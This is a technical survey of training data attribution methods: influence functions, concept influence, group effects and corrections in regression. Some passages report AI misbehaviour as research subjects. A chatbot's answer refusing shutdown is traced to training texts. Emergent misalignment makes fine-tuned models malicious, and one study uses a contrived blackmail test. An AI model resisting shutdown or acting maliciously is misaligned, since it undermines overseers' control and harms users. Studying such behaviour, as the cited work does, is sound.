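Schoenegger and Roth report that some pairs of methods, including plain gradients and influence functions, had negligible rank correlation but high accuracy on this test, and suggest that such methods might still substitute for each other. However, the test fits a separate, possibly negative weight for each query, so a perfectly reversed ranking also counts as predictable. An accuracy of 75% means that two rankings agree on three quarters of the compared pairs or disagree on three quarters of them. For the correlation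 to average near zero, the rankings must agree for some queries and be reversed for others, which would make one method a poor substitute for the other.

Agreement on the top few results is weak evidence too. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares methods for image generators and reports that all of them retrieved skateboarding scenes for a generated picture of skateboarding, including encoders that measure only visual similarity and have no access to the generator.

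A similarity score can be trained to match a gradient method. Kachler and colleagues trained a text encoder with 68 million parameters so that the cosine between its embeddings reproduces the gradient cosine in a language model with 4 billion parameters. The encoder was 35 times faster than the fastest gradient method they tested on that model. On the test with 66 toxic examples, it scored 0.65, nearly as high as LESS, while the same kind of encoder without this training scored 0.54. In a search for texts stating counterfactual claims, its recall in the top 50 results was 46.0%, compared with 49.9% for LESS and 34.9% for BM25.

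The encoder's accuracy drops sharply on data unlike its training examples. It also learns to approximate gradient cosine, which leaves out curvature and gradient size, so it could predict influence better than gradient cosine only by chance. AirRep, an earlier encoder, learns from the losses of thousands of small training runs instead. That is closer to measuring influence itself, but it takes much more computation to set up.

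## Which training texts shape a language model's predictions

Researchers can rank training texts by their influence on a language model's answer, then read the top-ranked texts to see what, if anything, they share with it. They have found shared words, grammar, themes and problem-solving methods, but for some behaviours they have found no connection that a reader would recognise.

### Shared words and shared themes

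Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to do this with large language models. They used EK-FAC, which approximates curvature one layer at a time, on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) found that the larger the model, the less the most influential training texts resembled its answer on the surface. When the answer was a chatbot's refusal to be shut down, the top texts for the smallest model shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the top texts were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. When the answer was a standard search algorithm with its variables renamed A, B, C and D, a text that repeated those letters had a high influence in the smallest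 model. In the largest, one of the top texts was the same algorithm in another programming language, with ordinary variable names. Simple facts were an exception, because even the smallest model's top texts often contained the information needed.

Influence across languages also grew with model size. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English texts that most influenced the shutdown answer, translated the question and answer into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the same English texts on the translated versions. It was negligible in the smallest model and rose gradually with size. Model size may therefore be one reason why Qin and colleagues' edits in English or Chinese often failed to carry over to the other language.

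The kind of text that ranks as most influential also depends on which layers the calculation includes. The top texts shared words with the answer when the calculation used only the lower or upper layers, and shared its theme when it used only the middle layers. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top text for the middle layers discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence without naming the index. Many earlier studies used only the last layer to save time, so they probably missed texts like this one.

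Copying from training texts seems to be rare. Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of it in the chatbot's ordinary answers. Their method can detect copying, since for six famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, the most influential training texts always contained the passage itself. A small fraction of the training texts had most of the influence, but even the most influential text usually had far too little to account for a whole sentence. These findings come from reading the most influential texts for selected answers, not from retraining the model.

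### The order of the words

Two texts can share words and meaning yet differ greatly in their influence on a model's predictions. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this order mattered, they wrote sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of Astrobia, and estimated how much each would raise the probability of his name after "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was".

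Rewording a sentence made little difference to its influence as long as the name came after the office. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the office from the sentence did not reduce it further. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, not from the fact. Sentences about an invented substance showed the same pattern.

Translation was similar. The texts with the most influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation mostly had English first and Mandarin second. Swapping the two usually cut the influence at least tenfold. In one example it fell from 0.116 to 0.030, compared with 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. (A score of 1 means that the log-probability of the answer rises by 1.)

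Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation. A model's lower layers process the preceding words, and its upper layers form its detailed predictions. Training on "George Washington was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent Washington's name but does not directly change how the upper layers predict it.

They also warn that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, so a full training run might still teach the reversed fact. Evidence from training suggests it usually does not. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and notes that the influence results would predict this. A model trained on a correction that states a fact in one order may therefore still answer the reversed question incorrectly.

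### Facts and procedures

For arithmetic questions, the influential texts tend to use the same method as the question rather than contain its answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by influence on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, or solving a linear equation. The researchers then searched the top-ranked documents for the answers.

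| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The larger model's lower figure for facts probably reflects harder questions, such as the year in which a particular library opened.

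A document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on other slope questions with different numbers. Influence on one factual question mostly did not correlate with influence on another. The correlation was also mostly absent for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so similar wording can't be its main cause. A document that explains how to calculate a slope therefore seems to have a small influence on slope questions in general, whereas a document about Mount Everest strongly influences only a few questions. Consistent with this, single documents usually influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

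The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and the full set may contain rare documents that matter more. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained documents with answers to individual steps, but these documents did not rank in the top 500. Ruis and colleagues also left out the influence of fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers.

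However, a low rank does not prove that a document had little influence. Yu and colleagues trained a model on invented facts and found that repeating a fact makes its source harder to find. When they raised the number of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. For TRAK, which compresses gradients at random, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. TRAK's share fell to nearly zero when they added irrelevant documents in the same format as the question.

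The evidence for a fact is in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole text obscures it. Common arithmetic steps such as 3 × 7 = 21 appear very often in training data, so the method may underrate the documents that contain them. This would not explain why documents about slopes rank so high for slope questions.

### Grammar with a known source

The top of a ranking is easier to judge when the experimenters know which texts taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues arranged this by filtering the training data in three steps:

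1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from those that do not.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property. Keep the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Check whether the sentences with the most influence on the full model's answers contain the property.

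They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and scored about 5 million sentences for each test. The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence *z* by how much more it supported the grammatical version *s*⁺ than the ungrammatical version *s*⁻:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

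Suppose a training sentence about an injured boy has an influence of 0.5 on both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If training sentences are ranked by the difference between the two influences, this one scores zero, even though it shares a topic with both. It ranks below a sentence with influences of 0.3 and 0.1, which scores 0.2.

The next table gives the highest share of the top ten sentences that contained the property, for the models trained on the most data.

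| Property | Example | Share of the top ten | Word overlap (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public texts | Paris is in France | up to 35% | lower |
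| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France | up to 26% | lower |

Most of the other sentences in the top ten for grammar were also relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" can help because it also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For words like "anymore", some of the top sentences contained only a negation and others only a word like "anymore". Even among sentences with both, about 30% used a different word from the one in the test, such as "ever" instead of "at all", so influence extends from one word to others that follow the same rule.

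For facts, the influential sentences were further from what a reader would expect. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Others stated the same relation for another place, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" without either name. Sentences with one name are far more common than sentences with both, which may explain part of the difference.

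Removing the sentences that support a fact also had little effect on the model's answers. For facts that the corpus mentioned at least ten times, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points with the mixed texts and 3.2 with Wikipedia. Only 52 facts with the mixed texts and 261 with Wikipedia were right in the full model and wrong in the filtered one. Some answers improved. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw could correctly name Prague as the Czech capital where the full model had got it wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to competition between the possible answers, which would mean that a text about one country can cause an error about another.

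The models were small, and each was trained only once, so the exact percentages could change with another random seed. The filters also miss some sentences, which would make the influence methods look less accurate than they are.

These results do not establish that the indirectly relevant sentences changed the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tests this by removing such sentences and retraining. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, Dai and colleagues set aside every sentence that matched a hand-written filter for the pattern. They then retrained without the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and, for comparison, without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They did this for five models with different starting parameters.

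Removing the influential sentences hurt accuracy more than removing random ones for every pattern in every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also hurt accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by word overlap. For the five patterns common enough to test, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern reduced accuracy less than removing the influential ones, which did not contain it. This is probably because many other direct examples remained.

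The sentences Dai and colleagues removed resembled the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. Their word overlap with the test sentences was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences, but they met parts of the structural filter at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. One test sentence, about patients who "didn't investigate themselves", had a relative clause between its subject and verb. An influential sentence for it, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", had the reflexive pronoun but no relative clause.

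Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's evidence lowered it by only 0.3. Patterns in the same grammatical category affected each other more (2.2 points on average) than patterns in different categories did (0.4). Retraining can therefore check how far apart grammatical patterns are, although only for large groups of sentences. The largest drops in accuracy also tended to come from patterns the models had barely learned, and the models had only 67 million parameters.

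### Influence on a concept instead of an answer

Someone may want to know why a model gives harmful advice, but any single answer contains a lot besides the harmful advice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model whose answer encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The standard influence function linked this answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief.

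Their method replaces the answer with a concept inside the model. They represent the concept as a direction *v* in the activations of one layer. The direction can come from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to recognise a trait from the activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features. If *a*(*x*′) is the list of activations at a test input, the influence of a training example *z* on the concept is approximately

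$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a(x')\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

This is the ordinary influence function with *v* · *a*(*x*′) in place of the model's output. It linked the revenge answer to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, almost all of it from the harmful half of the training set.

Leaving out the Hessian and simplifying the gradients gives a faster score called projection difference. It compares the activations for the training answer *y* with those for the answer *y*′ that the model would have given anyway:

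$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

If the training answer scores 3.0 on the concept and the model's own answer scores 2.8, the projection difference is only 0.2, reflecting how little the model has left to learn from the example. An even simpler score, the vector filter, uses only the training answer's score and would give this example 3.0. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 seconds, and the full method 1,170 seconds.

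Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model trained on incorrect medical advice may give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with medicine. This makes emergent misalignment a useful test of whether a method can trace distant effects. The experimenters also know which examples are bad, because they mixed them in.

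Researchers used four datasets (misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with mistakes), each half harmless and half bad. They ranked the examples by their influence on a trait called "evil", retrained on different portions of the ranking, and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 100. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating on every dataset, and concept influence did better than standard influence functions throughout.

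Training on a small part of the data could also do more harm than training on all of it. Kowal and colleagues report that training on all the insecure-code data gave a rating of about 1, while training on only the most influential part gave about 10. The rest of the data had apparently diluted the effect.

The fast scores worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with misaligned opinions. On the mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The filter measures whether a text already expresses a concept such as evil, and a wrong calculation does not express evil, even if training on it makes the model more evil.

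The vector filter was the best of the methods on real conversations. Fine-tuning on a full set of human-written conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter scored as safest also gave a score of 67, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. Most of the conversations were therefore unnecessary for that score, but the result does not show which ones raised the "evil" rating, because training on any small subset also means less training.

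### Behaviours spread over the whole training set

In a July 2026 post supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, Rosser and Lee tried to trace the behaviours that an ordinary fine-tuning set produces. They first checked their methods on emergent misalignment, using an artificial dataset whose harmful half was an unusually clear source of the behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

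| Examples removed by | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 0 | 0.0% |

Filtering clearly worked when a language model read and scored the examples. EK-FAC lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 12.2%, but random removal did nearly as well. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the 1.8-point gap between the two is about one standard error. EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did but left twice as many misaligned answers, so some risky examples probably matter much more than others.

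Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 25,000 examples from its published fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours that were more common afterwards:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal views
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
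- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number at random. Targeted removal reduced refusal, as intended, and the probe and the judge worked best. For the other behaviours, it was generally no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Removal using the probe seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had learned to act as an assistant unusually poorly and scored low on every behaviour.

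Two further experiments suggest that the behaviours themselves are part of the problem, not only the rankings. When Rosser and Lee trained the model on nothing but coding problems, it still developed most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal did not increase. Refusal did increase when they added the examples ranked highest for it to the coding data. Deleting the bold markers from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

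They offer two explanations. One is that fine-tuning does teach these behaviours, but through small contributions from nearly all the examples. If each of 25,000 examples strengthened a behaviour by the same small amount, any 10% of them would have the same effect, and no ranking could beat a random one. The other is that the model had already learned the behaviours as part of one or more assistant personas, and almost any chat-style training brings a persona out. A coding example would then influence political answers, even if the two texts had little in common, because both belong to the same persona.

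Rosser and Lee lean towards the second explanation for OLMo 3. Before fine-tuning, the model went through mid-training on 100 billion tokens, which included instructions and worked reasoning. Starting its response with "Okay," moved most of the behaviours, though not refusal, towards their fine-tuned levels. They also repeated part of the experiment on a version of the model from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on that version, especially for validating feelings, as one would expect if mid-training had supplied some of the behaviour. But it still removed less than they had expected, so the first explanation may also be partly right.

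The researchers' fine-tuned model was a rough copy of the published one. It gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model, so some of the measured changes may reflect how well it acted as an assistant.

One commenter on the post thought both explanations could be true, with the features that bring out a persona scattered through the texts in ways nobody can interpret. One of the researchers called this hypothesis reasonable. The researchers also agreed that their results do not apply to filtering pretraining data.

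The most direct challenge came from a commenter who quickly repeated the bold-text experiment with Claude's help. The commenter found that deleting bold from the right examples did reduce it in the model's answers, and suggested that the original test had changed only the coding data. In the repeat, the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original, possibly because the questions were different. The commenter warned that the repeat could be wrong in subtle ways too, so it is still unclear whether bold text has a traceable source.

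Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, so the broader result does not depend on that one test. The paper examines negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test, using a version of Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning. Refusal may be easier to trace because it depends more on particular data. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* found that training on the preference data behind the OLMo models, about 260,000 pairs of responses, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

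## How added corrections change the influence of earlier examples

Adding a correction to the training set changes the influence of the examples already there, including the mistaken one it is meant to fix. Influence scores computed before the correction can therefore be wrong afterwards, in size and sometimes in sign. This is easiest to see in kernel regression, where a formula gives each example's exact weight before and after the correction.

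### The three-point regression after a correction

Take the regression with training points at −2, 0 and 2, where the point at 0 has the label 1 by mistake, and add a correct example at 1 with the label 0. Finding the new predictions does not require inverting the whole matrix again. Let *m*(*x*) be the old prediction and *c*(*x*, *x*′) the old posterior covariance, which measures how the function's values at two inputs still vary together once the model has seen the data:

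$$c(x, x') = k(x, x') - k(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k(x')$$

A new example at *x*₊ with label *y*₊ changes the mean and covariance to

$$m_{\text{new}}(x) = m(x) + g(x)\,\big[y_+ - m(x_+)\big], \qquad c_{\text{new}}(x, x') = c(x, x') - g(x)\, c(x_+, x')$$

$$\text{where} \quad g(x) = \frac{c(x, x_+)}{c(x_+, x_+) + \sigma^2}$$

The function *g* is the new example's own weight function. *Corrected Kriging update formulae for batch-sequential data assimilation* (2012) gives the update for several new examples at once (kriging is what geostatisticians call this kind of regression). The covariance update contains no labels, so one can compute it before the new example has a label.

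Here *c*(1, 1) is 0.402, so *g*(1) is 0.402/0.502, or 0.80. The old prediction at 1 was 0.50, and the new one is 0.50 − 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.10. Collecting the terms that contain an earlier label *i* gives the change in that label's weight:

$$h_i^{\text{new}}(x) = h_i(x) - g(x)\, h_i(x_+)$$

The table shows the weight of the wrong label before and after three different corrections. All the other labels are 0, so these weights are also the predictions.

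| Input *x* | Before | Correct example at 1 | Correct examples at 1 and −1 | Correct copy at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| −0.5 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

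The correction at 1 works well on its own side but makes the error at −1 worse, raising the wrong label's weight there from 0.50 to 0.64. This happens because *g*(−1) is negative. Before training, the values at −1 and 1 tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.135. Accounting for the three training labels subtracts 0.276, which leaves −0.141. The wrong label keeps the curve close to 1 at the input 0, so if the curve is lower than predicted at 1, it must slope downwards to the right as it passes 0. A smooth curve with that slope is higher on the left, so its peak moves away from the correction.

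The rise depends on the assumed smoothness. With the exponential kernel, which allows the slope to change abruptly, the same correction lowers the weight at 1 from 0.30 to 0.03 and barely changes the weight at −1 (from 0.297 to 0.294).

A second correction, at −1, lowers the weight there to 0.14. It also raises the weight at 1 from 0.10 to 0.14 and the weight at 0.5 from 0.50 to 0.55, for the same reason as before. The range of misclassified inputs (those with predictions above 0.5) was originally about −1.0 to 1.0. It is −1.19 to 0.50 after one correction and −0.57 to 0.57 after both. A single correct copy at 0 works better than one or both of these corrections, because it multiplies the whole curve by 0.52 and leaves no prediction above 0.5.

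### Errors, curvature and features

In a neural network, a correction can change everything that goes into an influence score: the errors at the training examples, the curvature of the loss, and the learned features behind the gradients.

Correcting a prediction near a mislabelled example moves the model away from the wrong label, which increases the error measured against that label. In the regression, this error grows from 0.09 to 0.23 after the corrections at 1 and −1. The influence function's estimate of the wrong label's effect on its own prediction therefore roughly doubles, from 0.085 to 0.178. The true effect of removing the label falls from 0.91 to 0.77, so comparing the two estimates would wrongly suggest that the label had become more influential.

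The curvature changes because the new example constrains the parameters too. An influence function computed beforehand leaves this out, so it expects the correction at 1 to shift every prediction by

$$\frac{c(x, x_+)}{\sigma^2}\,\big[y_+ - m(x_+)\big]$$

This has the right shape but is five times too large. It gives a new prediction of −1.5 at input 1, instead of 0.10. In general, it overstates the effect by a factor of 1/(1 − *g*(*x*₊)), so the error is negligible when the new example has little weight in its own prediction and severe when that weight is large.

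Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, make the matching adjustment for removal by computing each example's influence with the curvature that would remain without it. For linear and logistic regression, this only requires dividing the usual score by 1 minus the example's leverage. They tested the method with logistic regression on image, text and audio datasets, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled estimates stayed close to the results of refitting, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effects. The gap was widest with few examples relative to the number of parameters and little regularisation (the penalty on large parameters). They also added wrongly labelled photographs of cars and lorries to a training set, one at a time, and the ordinary estimates again understated how much each had changed the model.

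Finally, a correction can change the learned features. Suppose a classifier has no feature that separates cats on sofas from chairs, then learns one from corrected photographs. The gradients for cats and chairs become less similar, which changes how much every cat photograph influences the prediction for every chair photograph, including photographs that nobody corrected.

An influence function computed before the correction can predict how the correction will change each prediction, including the new errors it will cause, although it overestimates those errors if the curvature stays fixed. The missing curvature is easy to add, because it depends on the new example's gradient under the old model. The result is then exact for squared error with frozen features, but approximate for cross-entropy, where the curvature also depends on predicted probabilities that change during training. Nothing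 computed from the old model can account for features it has not yet learned. Corrections are also often made in a separate round of fine-tuning, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, by Bae, Lin and colleagues, lists training in several stages among the things that influence functions fail to account for.

### Why separate influences do not add up

The influence of duplicated examples is non-additive, meaning that the group's influence differs from the sum of its members' influences. If the regression's training set contains the wrong label at 0 twice, removing either copy alone lowers the prediction there by only 0.045, so each seems hardly worth removing. Removing both lowers it by 0.951, more than ten times the sum of the separate effects.

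Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the ratio for *c* identical examples in linear regression, each with leverage *h*:

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - c\,h}$$

In the example, *c* is 2 and *h* is 0.475, so the ratio is 21. The ratio always exceeds *c* and grows without limit as *ch* approaches 1, where the copies alone determine the prediction at their position.

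The first correction at input 1 lowers the prediction there by 0.40, but an identical second one lowers it by only another 0.04. Adding up the influence scores of ten near-identical corrections would therefore greatly overstate their combined effect.

Hu and colleagues call the excess effect of removing similar examples amplification, and they call it cancellation when removing two examples changes a prediction less than removing one of them. The regression with a correction at 1 comes close to cancellation. At −1, removing the wrong label lowers the prediction by 0.64, and removing the correction lowers it by 0.14. Removing both also lowers it by 0.64, because the correction has no effect once the wrong label is gone.

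To find the group of examples whose removal would change a prediction most, people usually score each example once and take those with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail even in linear regression with perfect individual scores. They also tested removing the top example, refitting the model, scoring the rest again and repeating. This found groups with more influence at every group size they tried, for linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small network on handwritten digits. It can still miss a pair of duplicates, because neither copy ranks high enough to be removed first, and it cannot undo a bad first choice.

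### How well summed scores predict group effects

Summed influence scores can still rank groups of training examples roughly correctly by their effect. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Some groups shared a feature value, some formed clusters, and some consisted of examples with a large influence on the same test input. The researchers refitted a logistic regression without each group. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, even though the predicted sizes were often far off. The sums mostly understated the effect of removing a group and tended to overstate the effect of adding one, as in the regression.

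Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to the change in curvature. One Newton step, which recomputes the curvature without the group, was much more accurate on almost all of their data. They also constructed artificial data on which the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs. They could not explain why the ranking was so good. The hundredfold range of group sizes may have helped the ranking, since a quarter of the data usually matters more than a four-hundredth. All their models were logistic regressions, which have a single minimum.

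Later results are less favourable to simple sums. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, deliberately chose groups of similar examples and tested six combinations of dataset and model, up to a nine-layer image classifier. The rank correlation for summed scores ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on the harder combinations. Their own estimate adds a term for every pair of examples in the group. If *T* is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test set, the effect of removing group *S* is approximately

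$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla T^\top \sum_{i \in S} u_i \; + \; \frac{1}{2n^2} \sum_{i, j \in S} u_i^\top H_T\, u_j, \qquad u_i = H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i)$$

Here *H*_T is the matrix of second derivatives of *T*, and *u*ᵢ is proportional to the change in the parameters from removing example *i*. The pair term is needed because a loss is curved. Suppose the loss is half the squared error on one test input, the error is 1, and adding either of two similar examples would reduce the error by 0.3. Adding one lowers the loss by 0.255, but adding both lowers it by 0.42, which is less than twice as much. In logistic regression, the pair term makes similar examples with the same label partly redundant and similar examples with different labels complementary. A photograph of a cat on a sofa and one of an empty armchair may therefore be worth more together than the sum of their separate scores.

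This estimate had the highest rank correlation in all six settings, exceeding the plain sum's by as much as 0.67. But it misses some kinds of non-additivity. In a linear model, a prediction is a linear function of the parameters, so *H*_T and the pair term are both zero. The method would therefore give the same misleading answer as the sum for the prediction in the example with two wrong labels.

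Heo and colleagues also used the pair term to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter language model. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, penalising candidates that duplicated the effect of those already chosen.

| Selection method | Average score, seven tasks | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest influence scores | 57.3 | 19.4 |
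| LESS (gradient cosine) | 61.2 | 41.8 |
| Influence with the pair term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores worked worse than choosing at random, as would be expected if those examples mostly repeat one another. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few of the ten classes. Methods based on embedding similarity did better still on the mathematics task, at about 58, perhaps because its problems are so alike.

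A datamodel can also include interactions between training examples, but listing them all is impractical. The training images in CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs, and larger groups add more. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) represents the interactions in a compressed form and proves that those among redundant or complementary examples can involve many examples at once and still compress well.

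These results also matter for the linear datamodelling score, which relies on adding up the influence scores of individual examples. Hu and colleagues ask whether a method that does well on this metric estimates influence better or only fits the assumption that influences add up.

### Influence that changes sign during training

The influence of one example on another can change during training even if nobody adds or removes data. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things, such as a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

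While the network is learning what animals have in common, training on the dog lowers the loss on the sparrow. Once the network starts separating mammals from birds, training on the dog raises that loss, because the dog's features are now wrong for the sparrow. Training on the dog also lowers and then raises the loss on the cat, but the change comes later. In both cases, the harm peaks just as the network begins to distinguish the dog from the other animal.

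Three methods gave this pattern: Bayesian influence functions, a formula derived for the linear network, and leave-one-out retraining with the losses compared throughout training. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving the dog out for just 100 epochs at a time. Leaving the dog out around epoch 3,000 raised the loss on the cat most, and leaving it out around epoch 6,000 lowered that loss most. They measured these losses only while the dog was missing, so the test shows when the dog matters to learning about the cat but doesn't show how much the finished network depends on that period.

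Their explanation for the peaks starts from the covariance in the Bayesian influence function. Suppose the parameters are moving from one kind of solution, U, to another, V, and have probabilities π_U and π_V of being near each. The covariance then gains an extra term:

$$\pi_U\, \pi_V\, \big(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V}\big)\big(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V}\big)$$

where μ is an example's average loss near each solution. If the move lowers one loss by 0.4 and the other by 0.2, this term is 0.02 when the two solutions are equally likely and 0.007 when one has a probability of 90%. If the move lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative, so the two examples can appear to harm each other during the transition even if they help each other before and after it.

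Lee and colleagues then looked at individual tokens in a 14-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets improved the model's predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa, but this influence soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. Later, though, learning from an opening curly bracket could improve predictions of a closing one, presumably because the two occur in pairs.

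The influence between tokens that continue a repeated sequence also changed during training. If "A B" appears early in a text, a model that has learned this pattern, called induction, predicts B after the next A. The influence between such tokens began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then fell. In a second model that the researchers trained themselves, it rose sharply as the parts of the network that carry out induction formed. Giving these tokens more weight at that point made those parts form faster, and the effect was much larger than when the weight was added earlier.

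The language-model scores are correlations between losses, so they show changes of sign better than changes of size, and the model is tiny by current standards. But the toy network has a known structure and its results agree with retraining, so the sign changes are unlikely to be an artefact of the estimates.

A method that adds up an example's effects over many checkpoints can hide such changes. If training on the dog lowers the sparrow's loss by 0.3 in one stage and raises it by 0.3 in the next, the total is zero. That total may fairly summarize the dog's effect on the finished network, but it doesn't show that the timing of a correction matters. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) reports that examples from the early and late stages of training affect the final model more than those in between. The strong effect of late examples is unsurprising, since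 little training remains to undo it.

### When to recompute influence scores

With frozen features and squared error, the update formula gives the new weights exactly, so there is no need to start again after a correction. For other models, the old scores are usually accurate enough after one correction that has little weight in its own prediction. They overestimate the correction's effect by about 5% when that weight is 0.05, and by 400% when it is 0.80, as in the regression.

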